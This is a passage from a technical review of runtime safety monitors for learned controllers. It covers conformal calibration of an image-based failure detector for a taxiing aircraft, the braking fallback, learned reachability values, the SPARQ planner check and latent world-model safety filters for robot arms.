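Here α is the share of unsafe images that the designer is willing to miss, in this case 0.005. The detector flags an unsafe image exactly when its score is at most q. If a new unsafe image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Therefore

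P(alarm | unsafe image) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

This argument works for any classifier, good or bad. A bad one simply needs a larger q and raises more false alarms.

Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated the detector on 40,000 images and obtained q = 0.981, so it raises an alarm whenever the estimated probability of failure is at least 1.9%. With q = 0.5, the expected recall would have been 98.25%.

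Calibrating on safe and unsafe images together would give a weaker guarantee. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) notes that the standard method does not generally guarantee coverage for each class. For example, if a quarter of all images are unsafe, a detector could be right on 99.5% of images and still miss 2% of the unsafe ones. Calibrating each class separately gives a guarantee for each class, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls label-conditional coverage.

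Before the taxiing work, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrated warnings on dangerous cases alone in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, for a driver alert and a robot gripper. The method is attractive because it needs only about 1/α dangerous examples. For 99.5% recall, the rule for k works when n is at least 199.

So few images can be enough because the standard guarantee is an average over both the test inputs and the calibration data, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes. A designer with 199 unsafe images would get 99.5% recall on average across possible calibration sets, but about one set in seven would produce a detector with recall below 99%. With 40,000 calibration images, recall varies by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

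### Recall and accuracy by runway

Accuracy is the share of all images, safe and unsafe, that the detector classifies correctly. Each cell in the table gives the percentage under a clear sky and then under an overcast one.

| Runway | Recall, 2023 | Recall, 2024 with q = 0.5 | Recall, 2024 with q = 0.981 | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 with q = 0.5 | Accuracy, 2024 with q = 0.981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
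| Grant County | 91.5 / 92.2 | 98.8 / 96.5 | 99.5 / 98.3 | 95.9 / 97.0 | 95.3 / 96.9 | 90.5 / 94.8 |
| Atlanta | 97.4 / 95.9 | 99.4 / 99.2 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 98.2 / 98.0 | 97.5 / 98.8 | 94.3 / 97.9 |
| Eielson | 93.2 / 93.7 | 98.1 / 97.7 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 97.7 / 98.0 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 98.8 / 98.9 |
| Newark (new) | 96.3 / 94.2 | 95.3 / 96.7 | 98.1 / 98.8 | 96.3 / 96.7 | 94.9 / 95.0 | 89.0 / 91.1 |
| San Francisco (new) | 90.3 / 90.6 | 99.4 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 89.7 / 90.6 | 84.8 / 82.1 | 72.3 / 70.1 |

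With the conformal threshold, recall is below 99.5% in five of the ten tests. Chakraborty and colleagues write that recall is at least 99.5% in the training environments, but their figures for Eielson and for Grant County under cloud are lower. The shortfall does not contradict the theorem, because the calibration set contained no evening images and no images from the two new runways.

Recalibrating the threshold with images from the test conditions raised the average recall from 99.2% to 99.5% but lowered the average accuracy from 89.8% to 87.3%. Recall still fell short of 99.5% in four of the ten tests and was lowest, at 98.5%, for Grant County under an overcast sky. A single threshold for all runways can be right on average but too lax for one of them. A separate threshold for each runway would correct this, but calibrating each one would require unsafe images from that runway.

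A detector with high recall can still be wrong often. In San Francisco, the 2024 detector misses one unsafe image in a thousand, but 28% to 30% of its verdicts are wrong. Missed images account for at most about 0.1 percentage points of that error, so nearly all the errors are false alarms, and the detector flags more than a quarter of the safe images. The strict threshold explains only part of this, because accuracy was only 82% to 85% with q = 0.5. Luo and colleagues point out that a system that always issues a warning meets any recall target but is useless.

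Average recall before any conformal adjustment rose from 93.5% in 2023 to 98.0% in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. At Grant County, the 2023 tube covers positions up to 11 m from the centreline, and the 2024 tube covers positions up to 15 m. The runway's edge is 10 m from the centreline. If the test images came from the same regions, about one in eleven of the 2023 images showed an aircraft off the runway, compared with one in three of the 2024 images. Off-runway images are unsafe by definition and probably easy to recognise, so their larger share in 2024 may account for part of the improvement.

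An alarm can still prevent the failure only while the aircraft is on the runway, and including off-runway images also makes the detector's miss rate look lower than it is for those cases. In one Grant County test, the tube filled 25.75% of the 2023 grid, including 9.1 percentage points from positions off the runway. If the 2023 detector flagged every off-runway image, its overall miss rate of about 8% in that test would mean it missed 12% or 13% of the unsafe images taken on the runway. This is a rough estimate that appears in neither paper.

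### Which failures the detector misses

The detector's errors cluster at the boundary of the tube. Both papers show a pair of test images that look almost the same, although one state lies inside the tube and the other outside. The detector flagged the safe image and passed the unsafe one. Some such errors are unavoidable, because the label changes abruptly at the boundary while the image changes gradually. More training images would help only to the extent that the images contain the information that determines the outcome. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding earlier images as an input, which would at least show how the aircraft is moving.

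The detector's difficulty with new kinds of failure is a more serious gap. One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the detector recognised these failures poorly because no training runway had yellow lines. The detector and TaxiNet can therefore fail on the same image for related reasons. A recall of 98% or 99% doesn't reveal this weakness because it averages over all the unsafe images in a test.

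The guarantee also applies to single images, not to the whole run that leads to an accident. At 25 images a second, a run that ends off the runway produces up to 250 images inside a ten-second tube, and the detector can raise the alarm on any of them. But successive images are nearly identical, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the next, and if yellow lines are the cause, it may miss them all. If the misses were independent, even the 1.9% miss rate at Newark would be harmless, because the detector would miss two images in a row only about once in 2,800 cases.

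The mix of images in service also differs from the mix used for calibration. The designer calibrates the detector on images from random states, but an aircraft that starts near the centreline and strays first enters the ten-second tube at its boundary, where the detector is least reliable. The first alarm may therefore come some time after the aircraft enters the tube.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, obtain a guarantee for whole runs. A person watches simulated runs and stops any that become unsafe. The method keeps only the last state of each stopped run, so each failure counts once, however many images it produced. The monitor raises an alarm when the current state or image is close enough to a recorded failure, and conformal prediction sets the distance threshold. On average, at most a fraction α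 of the runs that end in failure have no alarm.

The method was tested on a drone that flies towards a gate using a camera. One person watched 200 simulated flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. On average, monitors built from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 good ones met the chosen miss rate on the remaining flights. An alarm on the last image counts as a success in the proof, so the person has to stop the flights early enough for the alarm to be useful. A designer could do the same for the taxiing aircraft by calibrating on one image per failed run, taken at the last moment when the fallback still works.

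Even a guarantee for each run does not cover a group of runs together. Luo and colleagues explain that missed warnings can be correlated, which may not worry an individual driver but should worry a company with a large fleet. The same concern applies to an airport where one evening's lighting causes perception errors in every aircraft.

These recall figures all measure agreement with the tube, which has no certificate. Suppose the neural tube leaves out a region from which the aircraft does run off the runway. Images from that region are labelled "safe" in both the training and test data, so the detector is trained to pass them, and each pass counts as correct in the test. The published recall could then be 100% even if the detector missed every failure from that region.

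To find such errors, the designer would have to run simulations from states whose images the detector passes and count how often the aircraft leaves the runway. The designer can also label the training images by such outcomes instead of by the tube. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a visual detector for general-purpose robot controllers on successful and failed runs. It adds a second network that predicts the consequences of the robot's next action, so the detector can raise an alarm before any trouble is visible. Outcomes of real runs are better evidence of failure than an approximate tube, but they cover only the situations in which somebody ran the robot.

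### Perception error and uncertainty as alternative labels

Many monitors evaluate the perception network in isolation, and some reject images that differ from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe this difference as at best a rough proxy for the network's errors, since a network can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. In a closed loop, the network's errors are also an imperfect guide to the system's failures. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* gives the example of a car whose prediction network wrongly expects parked cars to turn, which doesn't affect the car's own driving. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, therefore argue for judging how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions.

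Chakraborty and colleagues compared the tube with three measures of this kind. For each measure, they marked every state where it exceeded a threshold as unsafe and overlaid the resulting map on the tube.

The first measure was TaxiNet's estimation error. Chakraborty and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. At each threshold, the map included harmless states and left out some from which the aircraft leaves the runway, because the error alone does not measure how much room the aircraft has. Calculating the error also requires the aircraft's true position, which is available in the simulator but not in service, so a monitor based on this measure would still need a trained classifier. They trained such a classifier and report that it reproduced the errors in its labels.

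The second was disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. They trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and marked a state as unsafe when the five estimates varied too much. In one corner of the state space, the five estimates were similar but wrong. Networks with the same design and training data can easily make the same mistake. Nearer the centre, the estimates differed in states where the aircraft had enough room to recover. The result also depended heavily on the threshold.

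The third, SCOD, measures how unfamiliar an image is to one particular network. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that the training data fix some combinations of a network's weights tightly and others hardly at all. SCOD estimates how much the output for a new image would change if the loosely fixed weights were slightly different:

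Unc(I) = Tr(F(I) Σ)

Σ describes how much each combination of weights could change without worsening the network's fit to the training data. F(I) describes how sensitive the output for image I is to each combination, and the trace Tr adds up the products. A high value means the output for this image depends on weights that the training data barely constrain.

Chakraborty and colleagues found SCOD more promising than the other two, but its map matched the tube poorly, especially over the left half of the state space. An unfamiliar image may still produce a good estimate, and the steering law may correct a bad one.

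All three measures can also miss failures that do not come from errors in TaxiNet's estimate. An aircraft that is very close to the edge and points outwards leaves the runway even when the estimate is perfect. An error of zero cannot trigger an alarm, and there is no reason for the ensemble to disagree or for SCOD to flag the image as unfamiliar. The tube contains these states because it also accounts for position, heading and the aircraft's ability to turn.

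The papers support their claim of outperforming these methods with only maps for one runway and a few simulated runs, and neither paper gives recall or accuracy for a detector based on any of the alternatives. The comparison also uses the tube as the reference, so any measure that differs from it will look worse. The stronger evidence comes from the simulated runs, in which a large error proved harmless and a small one led the aircraft off the runway.

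### Slowing the aircraft after an alarm

Both papers test the detector in the loop with the fallback that cuts the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image, while TaxiNet continues to steer. Running the detector beside TaxiNet lowers the control rate from 33 to 25 images a second, so the detector adds about 10 ms per image.

The researchers then recomputed the tube for the aircraft with the detector and fallback. At Grant County, the unsafe share of the state space fell from 25.75% to 18.24% with the 2023 detector and to 14.83% with the 2024 detector. Even the larger reduction, 42%, left more than half of the original unsafe volume in place.

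Part of that volume could not be removed, because it consists of positions already off the runway. Both papers start from 25.75%, which suggests that both figures refer to the 2023 grid, since off-runway positions alone would fill a third of the wider region used in 2024. If so, the unsafe share of the states on the runway fell from about 18% to 10% in 2023 and 6% in 2024. This estimate is more favourable to the method than the published percentages, but 6% is still far too much for an aircraft in service.

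The weakness of the fallback is one reason why so much remains. The following calculation is likewise an estimate that does not appear in either paper. At 25 images a second, with every image flagged, the aircraft slows by 0.25 m/s each second. Stopping from 5 m/s then takes

5 / 0.25 = 20 s and 5² / (2 × 0.25) = 50 m

The tube's horizon is only 10 s, and at the end of it the aircraft is still moving at 2.5 m/s and has covered 37.5 m. In the earlier example, where the aircraft is 9 m from the centreline and TaxiNet's estimate is 4 m too low, the aircraft crosses the runway edge after about 1.2 s. Thirty flagged images would reduce its speed by only 0.3 m/s in that time, and the aircraft would still leave the runway. Braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in 2.5 s and 6.25 m.

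A harder brake would make false alarms more disruptive. At San Francisco, where the detector flags more than a quarter of safe images, an aircraft that stopped at every alarm might hardly move. With the gentle fallback, a false alarm slows the aircraft by only 0.01 m/s. The detector's accuracy therefore limits how strong the fallback can be, even though the safety case depends on recall.

The simulated benefit may also exceed what a real aircraft would gain. The published steering formula gives a turning rate that does not depend on speed, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly in the model. But a wheeled aircraft with a given steering angle turns at a rate proportional to its speed, so if it slows down and steers by the same images, it follows much the same path and takes longer. Slowing would then prevent a runway departure only if the aircraft stopped in time or somebody else intervened.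 The ten-second horizon also inflates the apparent benefit, because a slowed aircraft that leaves the runway after 12 s counts as safe.

The second fallback, in the 2024 paper, replaces TaxiNet's estimate with a simulated satellite position and heading whenever the detector raises an alarm. The simulated readings have noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each quantity, presumably 1 m and 1 degree. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the reduction in unsafe states as significant but give no figure. This fallback corrects the steering at once, so it addresses a perception error more directly than slowing down does. But a designer who has a satellite receiver running all the time could check whether its readings fall in the tube and would have less need for an image detector.

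### Labels for the original controller

Each label indicates whether the aircraft will leave the runway if TaxiNet drives it at 5 m/s for the rest of the horizon. This assumption no longer holds after the first alarm. An aircraft that has slowed to 2 m/s captures the same image from the same spot but has more time before it reaches the edge. The detector cannot account for this because a single image does not show speed, so it may keep flagging images after the danger has passed.

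The label also doesn't indicate whether the fallback can help. The detector treats a state with plenty of room for recovery the same as one from which even an ideal controller would leave the runway. If the fallback is slow, the designer needs labels from the tube of the combined system, including the detector, to know which starting states remain unsafe. Gupta et al. and Chakraborty et al. computed such tubes to evaluate the fallback but did not use them to relabel the images and retrain the detector. Retraining would change the detector and therefore the combined system's tube, so the designer might have to repeat the procedure several times.

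Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when a controller reacts to a detector trained on its earlier failures. Their simulated drone collided with obstacles in 52% of runs with a conventional planner. When they instructed the planner to avoid the region that the detector marked as unsafe, the drone still collided in 32%. The new collisions happened at the corners of the obstacles, just outside the marked region, where the detector had no examples. A version that left the original planner in control until an alarm, and then steered back towards a previously recorded safe flight, collided in 14%. This version visits the same states as the original planner until the alarm, so the detector's calibration remains valid up to that point.

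Replacing the controller has a similar effect. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the failures they had found, which shrank its tube by 20%. But the new network did worse than the old one in some states, and a detector for it would need new labels.

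## Safety values learned directly from observations

A failure detector classifies a single image, on the assumption that the original controller keeps running. A network can instead estimate the value function from sensor data, which also gives the remaining safety margin and shows which action would increase it. The designer then doesn't have to choose state variables for the monitor to measure, which helps with hazards such as a spill, whose state is hard to describe in numbers.

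### The discounted recursion

DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics. Reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its estimates from sampled steps, needs only examples of a state x, a control u and the next state x′. With discrete time steps and an unlimited horizon, the best-control value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

This is the earlier dynamic programming rule with the best control at each step. With an unlimited horizon, however, there is no end condition to rule out useless solutions such as V = −20 m everywhere. The remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

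V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Fisac and colleagues brought this discounted form to reinforcement learning in 2019, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) recounts. The discounted equation has only one solution. If a program starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to all states, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

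For a fixed controller, the maximum disappears and x′ is the next state under that controller. V then describes the fixed-controller tube instead of the best-control tube.

The braking car shows what the discount does. At 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, the learned controller brakes at 4 m/s². At one-second intervals the signed distance is 11 m, 3 m and −1 m, and at the stopping point V is −1.5 m. With γ = 0.9, working backwards gives

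after 2 s: V = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −1.45

after 1 s: V = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1.45) = −1.005

at the start: V = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−1.005) ≈ +0.2

The starting state looks safe although the crash is certain, because each step mixes some of the present distance into the value. Discounting can raise V but never lower it, so the resulting tube is an inner approximation, which is the wrong kind for a monitor. With γ = 0.99 the starting value is −1.33 m, and with γ = 0.9999 it is almost exactly the true −1.5 m. But a γ this close to 1 may remove only 0.01% of the error per round. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore starts γ at 0.85 for its robot arm and raises it to 0.9999 during training.

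### Values for newly observed surroundings

A robot in an unfamiliar corridor can measure nearby obstacles with a lidar, but it has no time to solve the value equation again for every scan. Derajić does that work before the robot operates. In four of the dissertation's five methods, a numerical solver computes V for example problems, and a network learns to reproduce the solutions. Some of the networks are hypernetworks, which take the observation as input and output the weights of a second network. The second network then computes V for any robot state in those surroundings.

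A controller needs the value of V and its slopes from such a network, not just a verdict of safe or unsafe. Model predictive control, for instance, plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. Suppose a car at 10 m/s is 15 m from the wall and its planner looks one second ahead. Coasting for that second leaves the car 5 m from the wall, which a simple distance check accepts. But the car needs 10 m to stop, so V at the end of the plan is −5 m, and a planner that requires V to be positive there rejects the plan. The planner compares many plans, so the learned function has to be fast enough to evaluate for many states at the controller's own rate. It also has to be differentiable, because the planner uses the slopes of V to improve a plan. Filters based on control barrier functions also use these slopes.

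For moving obstacles, one method learns a value for the robot and a single obstacle, then smoothly combines the values for all the obstacles present. This avoids training a network for every possible crowd, but the combination can be too optimistic, because a robot may be able to dodge either of two people but not both.

In simulations and tests on ground and flying robots, the learned functions prevented collisions better than geometric checks and hand-designed alternatives. They helped most when the planning horizon was short or the obstacles moved. This fits the braking example, since a planner with a long enough horizon would predict the crash without a learned function.

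The solver that produces the training data restricts these four methods to simple robot models. The fifth method replaces the solver with a search. If the controls enter the equations of motion linearly and have fixed limits, the best control at any moment lies at a corner of the allowed range, such as full braking with full left steering. The search tries sequences of these extreme controls and uses the best result as a training label. It may miss a way to escape, but any escape it finds works in the robot model over the length of the search.

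### Scoring a driving plan when perception misses a vehicle

The methods above take the detected obstacles as given. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a car whose perception system has missed an obstacle. Their network, SPARQ, scores the car's planned path assuming that an undetected road user is at a given place. Its inputs are the road map, the recent movements of the detected vehicles, the planned path, and the missed road user's estimated position and velocity, which a separate perception monitor must supply.

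The "Q" in SPARQ comes from reinforcement learning, where a Q-network scores an action in a given situation. SPARQ learns from scores assigned by a conventional planner, not from the safety recursion. The planner follows seven ranked rules, starting with avoiding collisions, then staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. A plan that scores above 225 counts as safe, one between 150 and 225 as risky, and one below 150 as safety-critical.

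The training data come from nuPlan recordings of real driving in Las Vegas. To create a perception failure, the researchers delete a vehicle from a recorded scene and run the planner without it. They then put the vehicle back and score the plan. This produced about 1.5 million training scenes, and training took two days on one graphics card.

The baseline uses DeepReach to compute a forward reachable tube, which contains every position the missed vehicle could reach within the horizon, and rejects any plan that enters the tube. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

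| | SPARQ | Forward tube |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for safety-critical plans | 92% | 92% |
| Precision for safety-critical plans | 72% | 35% |
| Checks per second | 42 | 100 |

For every 100 safety-critical plans, each method catches 92, but SPARQ raises about 36 false alarms and the tube about 171. The tube allows for anything the missed vehicle might do, so stopping can be the only plan it accepts. In one test scene, SPARQ instead proposed a lane change around the missed vehicle. In another, with a curb on one side and a vehicle on the other, it selected a plan that briefly left the road to avoid a collision.

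The method misses 8% of dangerous plans even though it assumes the worst case, probably because the scores also penalise offences, such as running a red light, that have nothing to do with the missed vehicle.

SPARQ scores about 256 plans at once in 0.024 s, so a safer plan is often available as soon as it rejects the current one. The rule-based method that the network imitates takes about 0.05 s for the same task, so the network is only about twice as fast. It also makes errors that the rule-based method does not.

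The 92% measures agreement with the rule-based score on recorded scenes, not collisions avoided on the road. The tests also gave SPARQ the missed vehicle's actual state, whereas a real perception monitor might locate the vehicle only roughly or fail to notice that anything is missing. SPARQ still has some use without that information, since it caught 96% of the planner's own unsafe plans when perception was correct.

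### Reachability inside a learned world model

SPARQ needs a list of vehicles and a map, but a bag of sweets in a robot's gripper has no such description. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) handles such cases with a world model, a network that learns from recordings how a robot's observations change when it acts. An encoder in the model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state z. Another part predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action.

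Their latent safety filter applies reachability analysis to z instead of x. A person labels the recorded images that show a failure, and a classifier l(z) learns to return a negative number for these and a positive number for the others. The discounted recursion then runs on transitions generated by the world model, so this step causes no more spills on the real robot. It yields both V and a fallback policy trained to choose the safest action. During operation, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and switches to the fallback if V at that state is at or below a threshold.

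Since l(z) comes from a classifier, V is no longer a distance in metres. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 in the experiments have no physical meaning, and the designer has to tune them.

The first test used a problem with a known solution, in which a simulated car driving at 1 m/s must steer around an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The world model learned from 2,000 random drives, using 128 × 128 pixel images and the car's heading. Compared with an exact grid solution, the image-based filter misclassified 2.4% of states, while a network trained with the same algorithm on the true state misclassified 1.9%. The image-based filter classified about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, which is the more dangerous kind of error, compared with 5% for the state-based filter. In 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the image-based filter's fallback succeeded from 240 and the state-based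 filter's from 246.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged the problem only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, whereas V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In 50 runs each, the unfiltered controller toppled a block in 18 (36%) and the filtered one in 10 (20%), too few failures to rule out chance. The filtered controller completed the task in its other 40 runs. A competing filter, which estimates the risk of failure instead of the worst future margin, reduced failures to 22%, but only at a setting that left 70% of the runs unfinished.

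The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill, and 150 of lifting it with one. The researchers trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag from the wrong end while the opening was secretly sealed. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle each. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle across 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter ran at 15 Hz, the same rate as the cameras.

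A new kind of failure normally requires recomputing V. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user define the failure set during operation as all latent states sufficiently similar to a given one.

### Safe futures that the model only imagines

The main objection to latent filters is that V can be no better than the world model's predictions. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised them as bags of sweets while the transition model still predicted the motion of a Skittles bag.

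Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When the simulated car's world model was trained without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if turning right was the only way out. But missing data can just as easily make a filter too permissive. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on drives that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. The recursion tends to exploit errors like this because it takes the maximum over actions, which favours whichever action has the best predicted outcome.

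Their remedy is to count unfamiliar transitions as failures. Alongside the world model, they train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on transitions like those in the training data and to disagree elsewhere. If D is the disagreement and ε a threshold, the recursion uses

l̃ = min{ l(z), κ(ε − D) }

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or if the networks disagree too much. V therefore also becomes negative at states from which the robot cannot avoid entering unfamiliar territory. The fallback learns to steer back towards situations the model knows, which an alarm for unfamiliar images alone could not do.

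The experiment used a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The world model learned from 3,000 runs. The table shows how often the stack failed under a controller trained by reinforcement learning and under one that imitates demonstrations. The varied blocks differ in size, weight and friction.

| Blocks and controller | No filter | Latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
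|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reinforcement learning | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Standard, imitation | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Varied, reinforcement learning | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Varied, imitation | 58% | 62% | 31% |

With the imitating controller, the original filter did more harm than good. Its fallback sometimes produced abrupt actions that were safe only according to the world model. The uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures in every row, partly because it kept the robot from finishing some runs. Between 8% and 31% of its runs ended in neither success nor failure. The share of successful runs still rose in all four cases.

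The researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower on a real robot arm. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware filter. Computing the latent state and the disagreement took less than 0.1 s on a desktop computer.

The new filter's benefit depends on gaps in the data. With 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, the original filter misclassified 30% of the simulated car's unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the new one. With 500 or more random drives, the two filters were equally accurate.

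Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with conformal prediction, calibrating on familiar situations because nobody has a representative sample of situations the robot has never met. This limits how often the filter rejects a familiar transition but gives no bound on how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. The taxiing aircraft's failure detector has the opposite guarantee, which limits missed alarms. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, as the five versions of TaxiNet did.

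The fallback can also have no familiar options left, for instance if the camera image is suddenly unlike anything in the training data. The robot then stops and waits for a person, which is reasonable for an arm at a table but not for an aircraft in flight. *When World Models Lie* (2026) extends this work with a safety analysis that adapts to wrong predictions.

### Hazards that the sensors only partly reveal

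Disagreement between networks does not help when a familiar image does not show the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tasked a robot arm with keeping a pan of wax on a hotplate below 72 °C. A filter using both thermal and ordinary cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter using only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

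They also estimated that a thermal image removes at least 80% of the uncertainty about safety, and an ordinary image at least 22%. Much of this gap does not show up in classification accuracy. The ordinary camera reached 87%, largely because most of the images were safe.

The researchers then trained a third world model to predict both ordinary and thermal images from ordinary images alone. Without a thermal camera, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The ordinary images still showed little about the temperature, so the filter acted earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps. The first camera-only filter also intervened often, but its fallback left the pan on the hotplate.

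In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spills were visible in the camera images but could not be predicted from them. For more than half of the 50 movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had estimated the probability of a spill at below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

The recursion for latent filters adds to this problem because it averages over possible next states. If nine out of ten imagined futures have a value of +1 and the tenth is a spill with a value of −1, the average is +0.8 and the filter lets the robot continue. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled futures instead. The uncertainty-aware filter has the same weakness because its measure of disagreement deliberately leaves out ordinary randomness, so five networks that all predict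 a one-in-ten chance of a spill count as agreeing perfectly.

For the bottle task, Kim and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold until the monitor would miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only version and the version with a touch sensor then both let the robot spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the version with the touch sensor allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. Full and empty bottles look alike on camera, so a camera-only monitor that stops the robot from pouring a full bottle will usually also stop it from pouring an empty one.

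*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder may give a safe and an unsafe state the same latent state even when the sensors can distinguish them, so the filter has to treat them alike. The paper measures this overlap from labelled transitions and uses it to compare three designs. The first adds a safety classifier to a finished world model, so the classifier can use only the information the encoder kept. The second includes the safety labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for safety. The choice of sensors also matters. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compares several sensor combinations for a simulated walking robot.

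## Errors in the monitor's own inputs and assumptions

A monitor that checks the vehicle's state against a reachable tube needs an estimate of that state. In a camera-based system, the estimate may come from the same network that guides the steering, so an error in it affects both the controller and the monitor at the same time.

Suppose again that the taxiing aircraft is 9 m from the centreline with its nose 15 degrees outward, and that TaxiNet's cross-track estimate is 4 m too low. A monitor that uses this estimate looks up a position of 5 m, from which the aircraft would turn back with more than 3 m to spare. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, and the aircraft leaves the runway as before. A failure detector doesn't need the state, but it can fail on the same images as TaxiNet, as with the yellow lines.

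### Margins for estimation error

If engineers know how wrong the estimate can be, they can make the monitor switch early enough to allow for it. Let E contain every possible error e = x̂ − x. The monitor hands control to the fallback as soon as

min over e in E of V_F(x̂ − e) ≤ m

Here V_F is the fallback's value function and m is the margin for the time between checks. The minimum is the value at the most dangerous state that could have produced the estimate.

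Suppose the braking car's position reading can be wrong by up to 1.5 m and its speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s, and the monitor checks every 40 ms. At a reading of 10 m/s, the car may really be travelling at 10.5 m/s. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s² and would then need 10.5²/10 = 11.025 m to stop. Adding the position error and the 0.42 m that the car covers between checks gives a switching distance of

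11.025 + 1.5 + 0.42 ≈ 12.9 m

With exact readings and continuous checks, a switching distance of 10 m was enough. The learned controller needs 12.5 m to stop the car, so it could do so by itself if it started braking at 12.7 m, but the monitor now takes over before it can brake. The same errors matter less at 20 m/s. The switching distance grows from 40 m to about 44.3 m, so the learned controller can still start braking at 50 m.

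The guarantee fails if the error exceeds the bound. If the position reading is 3 m too high and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the car is at most 9.9 m from the wall when the monitor reads 12.9 m. It hits the wall at 3.3 m/s or more, and the collision cannot be predicted from the readings.

A fallback that has to steer around an obstacle needs a position estimate, unlike full braking, so V_F must also allow for the fallback's own errors.

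### Independent sensors and consistency checks

A second source of information can break the circular dependence. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a monitor for a taxiing aircraft much like the one in the TaxiNet studies. The monitor reads signals from the navigation system as well as the camera network's estimates. The aircraft carries two networks. One is good overall but slightly biased on one side of the centreline, and the other is better on that side but far off in some positions on the opposite side. Based on earlier simulations, the monitor activates whichever network should be reliable in the current situation, or a fallback if neither is good enough.

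The monitor needs a rough estimate of the aircraft's position to choose between the networks. If that estimate came only from the networks, the choice would again be circular. The navigation signals help, but He and Schumann point out that none of the monitor's inputs are ground truth.

In *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), the second source is a separate perception program with no neural network. It clusters lidar points and fits simple shapes to the clusters, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car normally uses several neural networks, and a voting program excludes any whose output differs too much from the rest. When another monitor detects an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to the lidar program.

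Simpler sensors often lead to unnecessary stops. Ferreira and colleagues note that a laser signal does not distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles. An emergency braking system should stop for pedestrians but may only need to slow down for vehicles, so one that relies on the laser alone has to stop for both.

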